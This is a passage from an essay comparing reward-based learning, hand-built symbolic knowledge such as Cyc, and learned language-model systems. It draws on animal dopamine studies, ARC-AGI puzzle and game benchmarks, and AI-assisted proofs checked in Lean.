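These signals might also represent something other than values. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues fitted several models to the mice's choices, including Q-learning, which stores action values, and REINFORCE, which does not. All of them fitted about equally well and produced similar trial-by-trial estimates. The researchers used a Q-learning model for convenience, because its fit was numerically the best. A neuron that appears to track how much better left is than right might therefore be tracking only how strongly the mouse prefers left.

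Some of the neurons are harder to explain this way because they tracked how much reward the mouse could expect overall, which a preference for left over right doesn't include. But expected reward also affects attention and the vigour of movement, and Hayden and Niv warn that signals for these can easily be mistaken for value signals.

Model-fitting results also depend on which version of a theory researchers test. *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* estimated how mice changed their policy from one trial to the next while learning a visual task. Plain REINFORCE accounted for 30% of the change. Adding a baseline, which sets how much reward counts as neutral, raised this to 92%. Testing only the plain version might have led researchers to conclude that mice do not learn policies directly.

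Experiments on people have the same problem. In the widely used two-step task, a first choice leads to one of two coloured screens, where a second choice may win money. Choosing left usually leads to green but sometimes to yellow. Suppose a player chooses left, lands on yellow by chance and wins. A player with a world model should now switch to right, which usually leads to yellow, while a model-free learner should repeat left. People's actual choices show a mix of these two patterns.

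Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain that a planner could also produce the model-free pattern by choosing both moves in advance as one unit, as people do when tying their shoelaces. They changed the prize from all-or-nothing to a score between −5 and 5 so that the two explanations would predict different choices. They found that people use both model-free learning and action sequences. But the new task doesn't separate stored values from a stored policy, since REINFORCE would also make a rewarded first move more likely.

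### From animals to agents in general

Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving to a new theory that will either greatly improve the temporal-difference account or replace it. (Costa led the experiments with neutral cues.) They regard the basic finding of 1997 as one of the most replicated in neuroscience. Researchers still dispute whether dopamine errors concern only reward, and whether the brain uses them to learn values, policies or a model of the world.

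Neither outcome would settle what a general agent needs. If every mammal turned out to learn by predicting reward, this would show that evolution had produced one workable design. Mice, rats, monkeys and people inherited much of their brain structure from common ancestors, so they would not count as four independent cases of it. If mice turned out to learn policies without predicting reward, they would still satisfy the other half of the claim, since reward would have improved those policies.

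A counterexample would have to be an animal that acts flexibly with neither learned reward prediction nor learned policies improved by search. The rats in Costa's study come closest, because they learned how cues were related without any reward. But that knowledge helped them look for food only after they had learned that one of the cues predicted it.

These tasks also test very little of what makes animal intelligence general. The mice had hundreds of trials to learn when to lick or which way to turn. A more relevant experiment would put an animal in unfamiliar surroundings, change what it needs, and test which learned predictions and habits it uses to cope.

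## How hand-built knowledge and learned systems have performed

Machines allow a more direct comparison of built-in knowledge and learning than animals do, because engineers know which parts they put in. Cyc, the store of common sense that Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is the longest-running attempt to reach general intelligence by writing knowledge down, while language models are the largest attempt to reach it by learning. Many of the most successful recent systems mix the two, which makes it harder to say which part is responsible for their success.

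### What Lenat predicted for Cyc

Lenat began work on Cyc after two of his earlier programs had stopped making new discoveries. The Automated Mathematician, his 1976 doctoral project, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. One rule was to try a more general version of any concept that had very few examples. The program reportedly reached the prime numbers, then got stuck in elementary arithmetic and stopped. Lenat later estimated that each discovery drew on about 24 rules and that each rule contributed to about 24 discoveries, which would limit a program with 250 rules to about 250 discoveries.

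Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also invent new rules. It designed fleets that won a science-fiction war-game tournament twice in a row, but it too eventually stopped making new discoveries. Lenat concluded that a program needs a broad base of common sense before it can keep learning, and he decided to have people write that base in a project called Cyc. He predicted that once the base was large enough, Cyc would learn the rest by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments.

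In the 2025 essay *Cyc*, Liu estimates that the project produced about 30 million rules, using about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That is 15,000 rules per person-year, or about 60 per working day, at nearly $7 each. The number of rules is a poor measure of how much knowledge Cyc contains, since a single rule about species can replace a hundred million separate facts. Lenat's prediction of when the knowledge base would be large enough is a better test, and it failed, since Liu found no evidence of general intelligence nine years after that date.

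Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to return suitable patients and its reasons for choosing each one. Cyc's developers first had to add new information to it for this job. Commercial work has paid for the whole company since 2016, which makes it unusually stable for a small technology firm. But Liu found no sign that common sense gave Cyc an advantage, and argues that all its known commercial uses relied on standard techniques that companies such as IBM and Oracle also sell.

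### Why Cyc did not begin to learn for itself

Nobody has established a single cause for why Cyc fell short, partly because Lenat's company was secretive and never entered Cyc in public benchmarks. One likely obstacle is that reading requires much of the understanding that Cyc was supposed to gain by reading. To add a sentence to its knowledge base, the program has to choose among the sentence's possible meanings and express the right one in logic. If it chooses the wrong meaning, it will base later inferences on a false statement.

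Lenat's analysis of his Automated Mathematician suggests another obstacle. The program stored mathematical functions as short pieces of code, and a small change to the code often produced another meaningful function. Similar changes to a rule of thumb nearly always produced something useless. Gradient descent improves a network a little at a time, which requires small changes to have small, measurable effects. A store of logical statements can't be improved gradually in this way, and Cyc's developers had to find and fix mistakes one by one.

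Sympathetic readers think Lenat had the right aim. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees "wholeheartedly" that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world, but treats how to encode and use it as separate questions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat distinguished drawing conclusions mechanically, which he thought logicians had worked out a century earlier, from drawing them quickly enough. By that account, Cyc's difficulties were largely about speed, and its developers made real progress on them.

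According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Cyc inspired Google's Knowledge Graph, which holds more than 500 billion facts. At 15,000 entries per person-year, typing them in would have taken 33 million person-years, so Google must have gathered nearly all of them some other way. Most of these facts are also much simpler than Cyc's rules. In the same article, Leslie Kaelbling, co-author of the 1996 survey of reinforcement learning, agrees that symbolic databases help a system carry knowledge from one situation to another, but calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea" because common-sense rules have so many exceptions. Cyc could store exceptions, as it did with the Spaniards of Vitoria, but somebody had to think of each one.

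### The bitter lesson

Sutton drew a general moral from projects like this in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". As Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) summarises it, researchers keep expecting the next advance to come from building in human expertise, and methods that use more computation keep overtaking their work. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning. His examples include chess, where massive search on special hardware beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game.

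The chess example shows that the lesson is about hand-entered knowledge, not symbols. Deep Blue was a symbolic system that searched through explicit positions using explicit rules, and its evaluation formula was also written by hand. It won because it could examine far more positions than its predecessors. Cyc combined symbols with hand-entered knowledge, so either could have caused its failure.

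Sutton tends to treat them as one. He told Scientific American that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence seem to disagree. In a 2025 survey, a large majority of those who answered said that neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence, though a survey of opinion does little to settle the question.

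Language models depend on far more human knowledge than Cyc ever held, so the lesson does not show that AI can do without such knowledge. Their developers obtained it by training the models on text that people had written for other reasons, which is much cheaper than paying specialists to restate it in logic.

### AlexNot and puzzles with new rules

A program that finds its own rules by search would be a fairer test of symbolic methods. Case and Danger built one called AlexNot, which has no neural network, for *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of puzzles in the series based on Chollet's definition of intelligence.

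Each puzzle shows between two and six pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be "keep only the largest shape and turn it red". No two puzzles share a rule, so a programmer cannot write the rules in advance, and a handful of examples is far too few to train an ordinary neural network. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public without training.

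AlexNot searches for the program that compresses the examples best. Listing every colour in a 100-cell grid with ten possible colours takes about 332 bits. A 20-bit rule that gets 98 cells right needs two corrections of about 10 bits each, to give the cell's position and colour, for a total of about 40 bits. A 30-bit rule that gets every cell right is better still, because it needs no corrections. Minimising the total favours short, accurate rules, which are the most likely to work on the next grid. AlexNot runs an evolutionary search that generates candidate programs and varies the promising ones, guided by built-in pattern-matchers.

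AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set, or 16 of 120 puzzles, in about 30 seconds of processor time each. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per puzzle, while the winner of the 2025 contest spent about $0.20, more than 5,000 times as much. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, lists that year's three best scores as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%. AlexNot's score is close to the third of these, but the contest used private puzzles that developers could not study, whereas AlexNot was tested on public ones.

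AlexNot combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, while NVARC alone scored 24.0%. This suggests that each program solves some puzzles the other misses, though the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, and part of the difference could be chance.

By the end of 2026, learned systems were far ahead.

| System | How it finds answers | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles |
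|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Evolutionary search for programs | 13.33% | Public evaluation set |
| NVARC | Neural network | 24.0% | Private, 2025 |
| AlexNot and NVARC | Both | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard |
| Small neural network trained from scratch | Neural network with 76 million parameters | 35.69% | Public leaderboard, 2026 |
| Frieder's system | Language model that writes and tests programs | 87.22% | Public leaderboard, 2026 |

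*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the small network's score and Yi-Chia Chen's winning score of 91.25% on the private puzzles. Three other teams also scored above 85%.

The most useful comparison is between AlexNot and the last system in the table, because both look for a program that turns one grid into the other. In the last system, described in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, several copies of a language model write programs and test them on the examples, and another copy inspects and revises the answers. AlexNot gets its candidate programs from random variation and built-in patterns. A model that has learned from an enormous amount of text and code makes much better guesses, although it also needs four graphics processors for twelve hours. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so we can't tell from the table how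 much the better guesses contributed.

According to the survey in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), purely symbolic program search dominated the contest from 2020 to 2022, on the first version of the test. In 2024, when most entrants used neural networks, the best private score rose from 33% to 55.5%.

AlexNot is still a counterexample to the idea that solving unfamiliar puzzles requires a neural network. It doesn't predict reward either. It is less clear whether it works without a learned policy improved by search, because an evolutionary search improves the rule that produces its answer. AlexNot is also not yet a general agent, since it solves one puzzle in eight and works only with still pictures. Case and Danger say they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

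### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. Its score depends on how many actions it needs to complete each level, compared with people playing for the first time. Buntz (2026), writing in Research & Development World, reports that every leading system scored below 1% when the games came out in March 2026.

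GPT-6 Astra's two scores six months later, 62.7% and 99.9%, reflect a difference in what it could remember. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

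| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort with its reasoning preserved, but its score varied between 17.5% and 62.7% with notes only. This suggests that its main weakness in the standard set-up was deciding what to write down, rather than working out how the games work.

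*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the surrounding software. This is only partly right, because the software kept Astra's thoughts available but did not supply any rules or goals, and people who play the games also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize, however, believes that a generally intelligent system should manage with notes alone, since the standard set-up provides everything needed to solve each game. Later models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% without, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2%.

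This result interests supporters of symbolic methods because of Astra's notes, in which the model invented a compact notation for each game. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with its observations.

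These programs do the same job as the parcel robot's planner, but no person described the actions. Astra worked them out by playing and then wrote them down. Premise 4 of the original argument is that people cannot write such descriptions by hand for every kind of task, and here a learned system wrote them as needed.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) required models to work this way. Their software has a model decide which objects matter, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 13% on the public games without the software and 95.35% with it, with no change to the model's parameters. The gain is somewhat inflated because they used a higher reasoning setting to replay any game that scored below 80, then kept the better result.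 The improvement is still strong evidence that an explicit world model can make a learned system far more effective.

ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed, predictable rules and definite endings. A program can describe such a game exactly, but writing one that describes an office full of people would be much harder.

### Proposing a proof and checking it

Formal mathematics makes it easier to separate the contributions of learning and symbols. A proof assistant such as Lean is a strictly symbolic system. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* describes these assistants as programs that contain no AI and check whether an argument proves the stated claim. In the work on Erdős problems described earlier, Lean checked proofs that a language model had written.

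Lean could not have found those proofs by itself in any reasonable time. A program could generate every possible proof in order of length and have Lean check each one, but if a proof has 50 steps and each step has 100 candidates, there are 10¹⁰⁰ proofs to check. The language model instead generates a few good candidates for Lean to check.

A model can also find new mathematical results without a proof assistant. In 2026 a general-purpose language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed that had been open for almost 90 years. The counterexample is short enough for people to check with ordinary algebra software. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought it "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

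Long proofs are different because a single false step can go unnoticed among thousands of correct ones. OpenAI used two models for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The AGI Society reports that an unreleased model produced the proof, and that the less capable GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. Formalising a proof means translating every step into a language that a proof checker can read, which takes skill. Learned models therefore found and translated the proof, and the symbolic part was the checking.

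Lean, a hand-built proof checker, is a small part of systems that use language models to write proofs, but it is hard to replace. A second language model could review a proof, but it might miss the same error as the first. Lean applies the same rules every time, so mathematicians can trust a result without trusting the model that wrote it. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written.

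The essay on symbols and neural networks argues that removing Lean, a formal proof language, improved results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's 2024 system worked in Lean, needed people to translate the problems, and reached silver-medal standard. Its 2025 system reasoned in ordinary language and reached gold. But the models also had another year of development, and Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems in 2025 using Lean. The 2025 gold result shows that a model can do without Lean at this level, but the comparison doesn't establish that Lean held the earlier system back.

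### Who deserves the credit

Gary Marcus, who argued alongside Lenat for explicit knowledge, believes the success of combined systems vindicates him. His main example in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He describes its core as a fixed symbolic loop around the language model, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He also counts AlphaProof and every model that runs code as combined systems because, he argues, running code hands part of the work to symbolic AI. When Astra's notes came out, he called them "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

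There is good evidence that combining neural networks with symbolic programs saves data and effort. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, used a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they were arranged. She told Scientific American that a purely neural system needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while hers needed a tenth as many, and reached 92% with a hundredth as many. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, cites a robot that moved stacked blocks under the rules of a classic puzzle. With a symbolic planner, it succeeded 95% of the time on three blocks, against 34% for the best purely learned controller. On four blocks, a number it had not seen in training, it succeeded 78% of the time, and the learned controllers failed completely. A planner can describe these tasks exactly, which favours the combination.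 The results are evidence that combining the two is efficient, not that it is necessary.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call such combinations the most promising route to AI that can both recognise patterns and reason reliably. Brooker (2025) similarly argues from engineering experience that language models become more dependable as components of a larger system in which logical solvers handle the steps that have to be exact.

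*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* replies that symbols are tools for an intelligent system, not the source of its intelligence. Mathematicians write equations because they reason unreliably in their heads, and they choose what to write by intuition and experience. On this view, language models do much the same. The essay traces the idea to neural-network researchers of the 1980s, who already expected networks to use external symbols, so a model that calls a proof checker is consistent with their view.

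The experiments with obscure programming languages described earlier varied the tools and the models separately, which helps show how much each contributed. With a workspace for running code, GPT-5.4 went from solving almost no Brainfuck problems to solving nearly all of them, but weaker models with the same workspace scored far lower. Marcus's claim that Claude Code is better because of its symbolic design rather than its scale would need a similar test.

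Marcus's broad definition also makes it too easy for him to be right. If a set of if-then instructions makes a system partly symbolic, then AlphaGo Zero was partly symbolic, and so is nearly every program built around a neural network. In 2023, he and Lenat asked more specifically for a large store of explicit common sense and a program that reasons over it. Neither Astra's game notes nor the Erdős proofs depended on such a system.

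The learned part also accounts for most of the range of tasks these systems can do. General-purpose models now play unfamiliar games, write software and prove theorems, using different explicit tools for each. A Python interpreter is general too, because it can run any program, but something has to write the program. In these systems the model usually does that work, which specialists did by hand for Cyc.
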